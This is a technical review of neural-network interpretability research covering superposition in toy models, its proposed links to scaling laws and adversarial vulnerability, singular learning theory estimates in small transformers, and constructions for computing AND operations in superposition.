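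The threshold of 3 applies to this quadratic model with independent features. Scherlis and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with the ReLU and GELU activation functions. Features switched abruptly between no capacity and a full dimension at mild sparsity, and more gradually at high sparsity, without the original toy model's plateau at 1/2.

The quadratic model puts all the shared features in one large group, whereas the original model uses small perpendicular groups. With small groups, a suitable rotation can give neurons that each respond to only a few features, but with one large group, each neuron responds to many features under any rotation.

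### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than a shortage of dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can arise by accident even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

When an autoencoder is trained on inputs with one active feature at a time, penalizing hidden activity pushes each feature onto a single neuron. This is usually the neuron that happens to start with the largest weight for that feature. With m neurons, two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, interference pushes one of the features off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU keeps the outputs separate, so both features can stay.

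For n features and m neurons, this predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that means about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experimental results matched the formula closely. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

Because no two features were ever active together, sharing a neuron did not raise this network's loss. If features often occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, and training would tend to separate them. The experiment therefore shows that accidental polysemanticity is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

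Neurons can also look polysemantic because of how the features are oriented. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere and don't outnumber the neurons. In language models, a neuron that seems to respond to both rivers and finance may only be detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) treats such shared word forms as a confound in measures of superposition.

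Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would be much stronger evidence, but in a trained network, researchers must first identify the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines when that is possible.

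## Does superposition explain scaling laws and adversarial examples?

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model to study how networks store features. Other researchers have also used it to explain why loss falls in a regular way as real networks get larger, and why tiny changes to an input can make a network fail. Average interference between features might account for the loss, and worst-case interference for the failures.

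### Why loss might fall in proportion to width

Neural scaling laws describe how loss falls as a power of model size, training data or compute. If the part of the loss that depends on width falls as 1/mᵃ, where m is the width, then doubling the width halves that part when a = 1.

Most explanations trace these laws to the data. Suppose a network with m dimensions stores only the m most frequent features. Its loss is then proportional to how often the other features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling m lowers the loss by only 13%. In this model, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

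In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed a different explanation, which applies to networks that store all their features in overlapping directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions sum to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions therefore also averages 1/m, which is close to the minimum that the Welch bound allows when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Interference is proportional to overlap and is squared in the loss, so the loss it causes should fall as 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies.

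Liu and colleagues tested this on toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Weight decay normally shrinks a network's weights during training. When they reversed it to push every feature's vector toward length one, the models stored all the features. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. With ordinary weight decay, the models dropped rare features, and only power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

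The prediction changes when feature frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps near the minimum, so the rarest features must share space and interfere more. If errors on these features make up most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). In the simulations, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α−1), so it began to depend on the data at about α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. A sum of two fixed power laws would eventually follow the smaller exponent, not the larger, so the rule must depend on how training divides space between common and rare features.

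### Does the output layer explain the whole network?

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1, for which the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/m. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 on four text datasets. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

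The main objection is that a matching exponent doesn't show what causes the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements cover only the output layer. The argument linking overlaps to a language model's loss also assumes that the final hidden vector already points toward the right token, so it leaves out any mistake earlier layers make in choosing that token.

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so a loss that falls with depth can look like a loss that falls with width. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed a formula that includes both:

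L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and the c's are fitted constants. They attribute the width term to superposition, the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out each other's errors, and the time term to the softmax. With these exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits both Pythia and Chinchilla well, although Pythia covers too few sizes to test width and depth closely. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its data can't separate the width term from the depth term.

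If the formula is right, superposition explains only part of the scaling law. For models that make the best use of their computing power, the time, width and depth terms have the ratio 3:2:1, so interference would account for about a third of the loss above L₀.

Scaling laws can also arise in other theories. Eric Michaud and colleagues derive them by assuming that networks learn separate skills in order of frequency. Other theories model learning as fitting a smooth function or surface, with an exponent that depends on the structure of the data. Jinyeop Song and colleagues predict the same 1/m law without superposition. In their account, many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task requires. A better test than measuring the exponent would be to change the overlaps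 or the feature frequencies at a fixed width and see whether the loss changes as the superposition theory predicts.

### From some features to all of them

The 2025 simulations used reversed weight decay to make the models store every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, asked when storing every feature gives the lowest loss. To answer this, they compared the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from storing it.

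Suppose there are n equally common features, of which E are active on average, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. The mean square of an active value is 4/3. A feature is active with probability E/n, so ignoring it costs about

(4/3) · E/n

Storing the feature exposes it to interference. About E active features each contribute an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference has a variance of about (4/3) · E/m. To filter this out for inactive features, the negative bias has to be about √(2 ln(n/E)) times the standard deviation of the interference. It also distorts the feature's value when the feature is active, and lengthening the direction only partly corrects this. Guo and colleagues calculated that the remaining error costs about

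(2/3) · (E²/(nm)) · ln(n/E)

The two costs are equal when m is ½ E ln(n/E). But each stored feature also interferes with all the others, which doubles the real cost of adding the last one. Storing every feature is therefore worthwhile only above the critical width

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, the critical width is about 265 dimensions. Doubling the total number of features would add only about 35 dimensions, but doubling the number active would raise the critical width to about 460. The derivation assumes that E is much larger than 1 and much smaller than n, and it predicts the growth of the critical width better than its exact value. The critical width grows at the same rate as in compressed sensing.

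Trained models followed this pattern. In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all the features had the same statistics. The fraction of features stored rose continuously with width until it reached 1, whereas the smallest toy models jumped between shapes. Even the narrow models stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurred on both sides of the transition.

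The 1/m law applies only above the critical width. Well below that width, most of the loss comes from ignored features and depends little on width. Above the critical width, the loss also grows roughly as E². Liu and colleagues had found a loss roughly proportional to E, but in models where features occurred with unequal frequencies and at most about 7.5 were active on average.

Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the rarest features are the last ones worth storing. Guo and colleagues studied this only for moderate inequality, with an exponent of 0.2 in one main example, compared with about 1 for tokens in real text. They also cite an experiment by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka in which small models learned to imitate a larger language model. The small models' loss stopped improving below a critical width that grew in the same way. This is suggestive, but calculating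 the critical width for a language model's hidden layers requires knowing how many features they contain and how many are active at once.

### How interference could cause adversarial examples

A classifier may label a picture of a truck as a car after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. Adversarial examples like this often fool several independently trained networks.

In the toy model without superposition, the output for feature 1 depends only on input 1. With superposition, the weights from all the inputs to that output look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can change many of the other inputs slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the effects on the output add up. These effects rarely add up on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

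The feature dimensionality Dᵢ shows how large the effect can be. For an input change of fixed length, the largest shift in output i is proportional to the length of its row of weights. If every feature direction has length one, the row's squared length is 1/Dᵢ. Without the ReLU and the bias, the squared error from the worst attack would therefore be proportional to the number of features per dimension.

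Elhage and colleagues measured almost this relationship. They used attacks a tenth as long as the average input and calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to apply the result to real networks because adversarial examples already had good explanations that did not involve superposition. One, proposed by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that classifiers rely on fragile "non-robust" features.

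### Causal tests in small models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. First they trained 30 models at different levels of sparsity. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when the features formed antipodal pairs. Changing sparsity also changes the data, so this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of superposition. But sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, which should make attacks less effective, so the change in data probably weakened the trend rather than caused it.

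Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mixture of normal and attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. These models stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. In one comparison, average interference was about half that of a normally trained model. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training earlier, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to remove superposition completely. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

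*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of the other 70, "non-robust" features by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest sparsity levels, a normally trained model kept all 100.

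This experiment establishes a cause in the toy model, but its design made the result likely. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attacks were roughly 0.9 long even at the highest sparsity, so an attacker could easily overwrite any weak feature. The weak features also contributed very little to the loss. Non-robust features in an image classifier may be much more useful than these, and the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training would remove them in the same way.

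The clearest evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability comes from small classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave a network evidence for k classes and asked which class had the most. The network had to compress the evidence into m numbers before scoring the classes. If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions for reading the scores of classes a and b, the best small change for turning answer a into answer b is

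δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

An attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_b − w_a, including classes other than a and b. Attacks found by a standard algorithm, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss, closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

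When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues added classes while keeping the width fixed, and accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

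The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange the classes similarly. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

### Evidence from image classifiers

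Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the output. They compared how strongly an attack affected each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack's direction. With ten classes and two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, even with the original class and the attacker's target excluded. With ten dimensions, it was only 0.16. This is correlational evidence that attacks follow the overlaps when the layer has far fewer dimensions than there are classes.

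The same networks give a reason to doubt that superposition is the main cause. Shi and colleagues note that adversarial robustness stayed low and nearly constant across widths, so overlap between the class directions cannot be necessary for vulnerability, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

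Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. The change in training probably caused the better reconstruction, but activations could also become easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to overlap between features. Even if the interpretation is correct, the experiment shows that robustness affects superposition, not that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable to adversarial examples.

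Bereska and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard for the network's size, but could increase it when the network had spare capacity. This contradicts the idea that robustness always requires less superposition, although both measures depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover a network's features. A direct test would change the overlap between features in an ordinary classifier without changing its width or task, but Gorton and Lewis knew of no method for controlling superposition in real networks.

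## What has singular learning theory learned from the toy problems?

During training, the toy model of superposition suddenly jumps from one polygon to another, and a small transformer suddenly forms induction heads. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book as a theory of Bayesian statistics, offers a general account of such changes. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the research organization Timaeus have used the two toy problems to test how much of the theory applies to neural networks.

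### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Ordinary statistics usually assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions. With enough data, the plausible settings then form a small bell-shaped cloud around the best one. Neural networks break this assumption, and statisticians call models that do so singular. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces instead of a single point, and the bell-shaped approximation fails.

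Watanabe's theory considers the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, and one along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance adds 1/4. For example, if a model has two parameters u and v and its loss is (u + v)², λ is 1/2 instead of 1 because the loss depends only on their sum.

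Bayesian learning doesn't choose one setting. It gives every setting a probability, proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of samples and L is the loss. Within one region of settings, called a phase, those whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n have almost no probability. The others fill a volume of about n^(−λ), so the whole phase has a probability proportional to about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the phase's free energy:

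F ≈ nL + λ log n

The phase with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose a simple phase has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex one has L = 0.08 and λ = 5.

| Samples | Free energy, simple phase | Free energy, complex phase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| 1,040 | 117.9 | 117.9 |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 442.6 |

At 100 samples, the simple phase is more than 100,000 times as probable as the complex one. Near n = 1,040 the complex phase becomes more probable, a swap called a Bayesian phase transition. It happens because nL grows faster than log n, so the better fit eventually outweighs the extra complexity.

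### Polygons as phases

To test the formula on a network, one needs to know its phases and their values of L and λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked these out for the toy model with two hidden dimensions. They assumed features so sparse that exactly one is active at a time, with a value x between 0 and 1. When feature j is active, output i should be 0 but is ReLU(ax + b), where a is the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ and b is the bias of output i. If b is negative and a is greater than −b, the average squared error is

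(a + b)³ / (3a)

If a is positive but smaller than −b, the error is zero. In the best pentagon, neighboring features have a = 0.42 and b = −0.28, so the error is about 0.002, compared with 0.060 without the bias. Adding up such terms gives an exact formula for the loss at any weights.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. With six features, the important critical points are two pentagons and a hexagon. Both pentagons store five features. For the sixth, one always outputs zero and the other always outputs the feature's average value.

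| Arrangement | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output zero | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth output average | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Each of these coefficients is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions are constrained and λ is 17/2, or 8.5. At the first pentagon, the sixth feature's two coordinates and its bias can also vary slightly without changing the loss, which leaves 14 constrained directions and a λ of 7. At the second pentagon, those three parameters are constrained, so λ is again 8.5.

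The pentagon should therefore be more probable for small datasets and the hexagon for large ones. Using only L and λ, the predicted switch is at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which counts against the hexagon because it favors small weights, and the prediction rose to 601. They then drew random parameter settings from the actual Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each sample size, and found that the hexagon became more probable between 600 and 700 samples. With five features, the theory also correctly predicted that one variant of the square would never become the most probable arrangement, although it has a lower loss than the plain square.

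This is a successful quantitative prediction, but it depends on the constant, which changed the answer by about a third. The formula holds for large n, and its constant terms are poorly understood. Below about 400 samples, the researchers could no longer classify the sampled settings reliably.

### Sample size and training time

A Bayesian transition is a change in the most probable phase as the size of the dataset changes. Elhage and colleagues saw drops in loss during a single training run, as the weights changed on fixed data. Chen and colleagues call these dynamical transitions. The transitions that Guo and colleagues studied depend on width instead. Bayesian and dynamical transitions don't have to match mathematically, because gradient descent follows one path through the weights and may never reach the most probable phase.

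To compare them, the team trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting near a square or from settings drawn from the Bayesian distribution at 100 samples. The loss settled on plateaus that matched the polygons from the theory. When a network moved between plateaus, its loss fell and its estimated λ rose. Runs went from simpler to more complex variants of the square, and some then moved to the first pentagon and on to the second.

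No training run went from a pentagon to the hexagon, although this was the transition the theory predicted best and the hexagon is the most probable arrangement at 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may occur only rarely, and that high-loss regions can separate two phases. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one phase to another, a Bayesian transition between the same two phases exists at some sample size. Most transitions they observed fit this hypothesis, but two between variants of the square were inconclusive because the corresponding Bayesian transitions would occur at very small sample sizes, where the formula is least reliable.

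The hypothesis does not predict when a transition will happen in training. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Anish Lakkapragada, a statistics student at Yale, proposed that the time a network takes to change phase grows exponentially with the drop in its free energy. The proposal is modeled on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules must cross.

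The first test used small networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can memorize their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction, but the points were widely scattered. The second test used 60 toy models of superposition, and the relationship ran opposite to the prediction. It reversed again when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to decide where each transition began, so the result was inconclusive. The experiment also measured the difference in energy between the two sides of the barrier, whereas an Arrhenius law depends on the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists estimating that height as future work.

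### Can a tractable problem validate the theory?

The toy model is useful because it is one of the few neural networks where theorists can calculate λ exactly and compare it with what happens. But the calculation works because the model is so simple, with 18 parameters, two hidden dimensions and one active feature at a time. For the pentagons and the hexagon, counting free directions gives the right λ, so these shapes don't test the harder mathematics Watanabe developed for more complicated singularities. The squares are more complicated, and with six features Chen and colleagues had only estimates of the squares' coefficients.

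Watanabe proved the free energy formula under stated conditions, so it doesn't need validation from a toy model. It is still uncertain whether the formula is accurate at realistic sample sizes and whether ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning. The toy model provides encouraging evidence of the formula's accuracy, but only for one small network. It also supports the idea that ordinary training and Bayesian learning share a set of phases, but not that they go through them in the same order or on the same timetable. These results give some reason to try the method on language models, where it would need to be tested separately.

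### Developmental stages in a small transformer

In a language model nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it. Starting from the trained weights, a sampler takes many small random steps. The gradient pulls it toward low loss, and a second force pulls it back toward the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the trained weights)

where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If many directions are free, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

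In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this to a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They divided training into stages at the points where λ̂ levels off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Training steps | What developed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
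| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of several tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No major change found |

The curve therefore shows when the induction circuit forms, even though the method uses no definition of an induction head. The heads that later became the previous-token and induction heads began to share parts of the residual stream in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed induction.

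The evidence is correlational, despite the word "drives" in the title, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link remains to be established. They also found that the estimate of λ fell while previous-token heads were forming, which the theory had not led them to expect. In the standard picture, networks move from simple solutions to complex ones. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so the result doesn't contradict the formula, but they had no full explanation for it. Other accounts of how induction heads form, such as that of Muşat and colleagues, follow the weights directly and predict an order and a timescale, which the stage analysis does not.

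### Coefficients for single heads

The same method can measure one attention head at a time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) froze all the other weights and let the sampler move only those of the chosen head. The heads' coefficients were similar at first but diverged during training. When the team grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had identified by other means. Induction heads and heads that match brackets ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorized many common token sequences ended with high ones. This fits the idea that λ measures complexity, since a short rule can describe what an induction head does but a memorized list needs a longer description.

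Measuring the coefficient on different kinds of text gives more detail. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same final coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at the predictions that suffered most. These involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code. The coefficient had pointed to a difference that the usual definition of an induction head misses, although the check relied on examples.

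### Susceptibilities

A third measure asks how a head would respond to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the term susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. For head C and a token y in context x, it is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in overall loss when the sampler changes only head C, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token, and Cov is their covariance across the sampled weights. If changes that raise the overall loss also raise the token's loss, χ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. If they lower the token's loss, χ is positive, and the head probably makes the token harder to predict. The researchers compare these values after subtracting each head's average.

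Baker and colleagues calculated a table of susceptibilities for many tokens and all 16 heads in the same kind of 3-million-parameter model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table. The first pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others and linked them to repeated token pairs. The same division appeared in all four models they trained from different starting points.

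The second pattern explains only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Researchers had also identified the circuit in this model beforehand, so they knew what to look for. The result shows that the method can recover a known circuit, which is weaker evidence than finding an unknown one would be.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to predict how changing the data would affect training. If susceptibilities show how a change in data affects each part of the model, one can work backward from a desired change in the model to the data that should produce it. When they gave more weight to the tokens that the second pattern links to the induction circuit, the circuit formed sooner. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it. This shows that the tokens matter, but it is not surprising, since other experiments have shown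 that induction heads need repeated pairs to learn from.

Their second experiment depends more heavily on the theory. Small transformers had to classify sequences of brackets, and they could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by only checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the λ of one algorithm more than that of the other and gave those examples more weight. The proportion of trained models that used each algorithm shifted as predicted. The most useful examples almost satisfied one of the two rules, and a person might also have chosen them. Still, this is the best case so far of the theory predicting the result of ordinary training, although Wang and Murfet note that the step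 from Bayesian probability to ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

### Are the estimates reliable in larger models?

By 2026 the methods had reached larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar values. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall in a different cluster from those that mark italics. About half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. The same tokens also clustered together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the team searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling gets harder as the number of parameters grows. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from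 Physical Data* (2026) applies the method outside language.

All of this depends on the sampler. Even in the toy model, the estimates were only roughly right. The estimate for the first pentagon was 7.7, where the true value is 7. The estimates were 9.9 for the second pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, where the true value is 8.5 for both. With poorly chosen settings, the sampler moved from the squares to a different arrangement with a lower loss, which made some of the estimates for the squares negative. A true λ cannot be negative.

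Lakkapragada's other experiments compared estimates with theory in models where λ is known. For a linear network that compresses 100 inputs into r numbers, the formula is 100r − r²/2. The estimates followed the shape of this curve but were about 13% too low. For polynomials, they were further below the theoretical value, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Lakkapragada attributes this to different coefficients giving the same function on that range, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that x¹⁰⁰ is almost zero when x is at most 0.5, so its coefficient has too little effect on the loss for the sampler to detect. Any estimate uses finite changes in loss, whereas the true λ describes the limit as those changes shrink to zero.

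Defenders of the method reply that comparisons matter more than exact values. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but have reason to trust how the estimates rank heads. Better samplers may also help. Samplers that adapt their step sizes performed best in *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark that uses linear networks with known coefficients and up to about 100 million parameters. Linear networks are a limited guide to transformers, though, whose true coefficients are unknown.

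In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a more demanding test on a billion-parameter Pythia model at 154 points in its training. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. This casts doubt on the absolute values of other teams' earlier estimates at this scale, for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

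Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed the same. They had already used interventions to find the heads and MLPs that match brackets, which gave them an independent standard for comparison. When a component's effect on the task changed between two points in training, the curvature of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more informative about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a component that had already joined the circuit.

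Curvature is a much older measure than λ, so this result also leaves open how much the newer theory adds. Hoogland and colleagues had found that standard measures of curvature did not reveal the stage boundaries in a small transformer trained on regression, while λ̂ showed them clearly. But the two studies used different models, tasks and samplers. Repeating the stage analysis on a larger model, with samples confined in the same way as in Ji and colleagues' study, would show whether λ̂ still has an advantage.

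## Can a network compute with features in superposition?

The toy model of superposition compresses a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A useful network must also produce features that were not in its input. Suppose a layer stores "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog" along overlapping directions. The next layer can read either one with a linear map, but it needs a nonlinear step to output 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. If every such step takes its own neuron, the network can compute only as many new features as it has neurons, even if it can store more.

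### The absolute-value experiment

Elhage and colleagues tested whether computations can share neurons by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. If features don't share neurons, each needs two to compute its absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

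They then gave the network 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no two features shared a neuron. When features were active 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. At 3%, a few neurons served many unimportant features, and at 0.1%, every neuron served many. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it detected a single property. Researchers had seen similar neurons in language models.

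In one trained network, Elhage and colleagues traced how two features, a and b, shared a neuron:

h = ReLU(2a − ½b)

The neuron handles positive values of a and negative values of b. It contributes ½h to the output for |a| and 2h to the output for |b|. If only b is active, with value −0.6, then h is 0.3. The output for |b| is 0.6, which is correct, and the output for |a| is only slightly wrong, at 0.15 instead of 0. If only a is active, with value 0.6, then h is 1.2. The output for |a| is 0.6, which is correct, but the output for |b| is 2.4 instead of 0.

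Another neuron cancels this large error. When a is positive, it pushes the output for |b| below zero, and the final ReLU sets that output to 0. If b is also active, the output for |b| may be too low, but sparse features are rarely active together.

### Computing every pair at once

The experiment showed that sharing is possible, but not how much. The forum post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) posed a problem that theorists could analyze, called universal AND. The input is n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active. A single layer must make the AND of every pair readable by a linear map.

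One neuron can compute the AND of two binary inputs, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. To compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough when the number of features is large. They connect each neuron to a random group of inputs and subtract 1, so that it responds only when at least two inputs in its group are active. To read the AND of a pair, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs.

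A small example with hand-picked groups shows how this works. Take eight inputs, A to H, and 14 neurons connected to these groups:

ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Each of the 28 possible pairs is in exactly three groups. The AND of A and B is the average of the neurons for ABCD, ABEF and ABGH.

| Active inputs | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
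| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If at most two inputs are active, a false reading is never above 1/3, so a threshold of 1/2 gives all 28 ANDs correctly with half as many neurons. With three active inputs, a false reading can reach 2/3. With four, it can reach 1, so no threshold works.

Random groups do the same on a larger scale. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, about log⁴ n neurons connect to any given pair of inputs. As the layer gets wider, fewer of these neurons also connect to any third input, so other active inputs disturb the average less. For a fixed k, a width proportional to log⁸ n / ε² is enough to read every AND with an error below ε.

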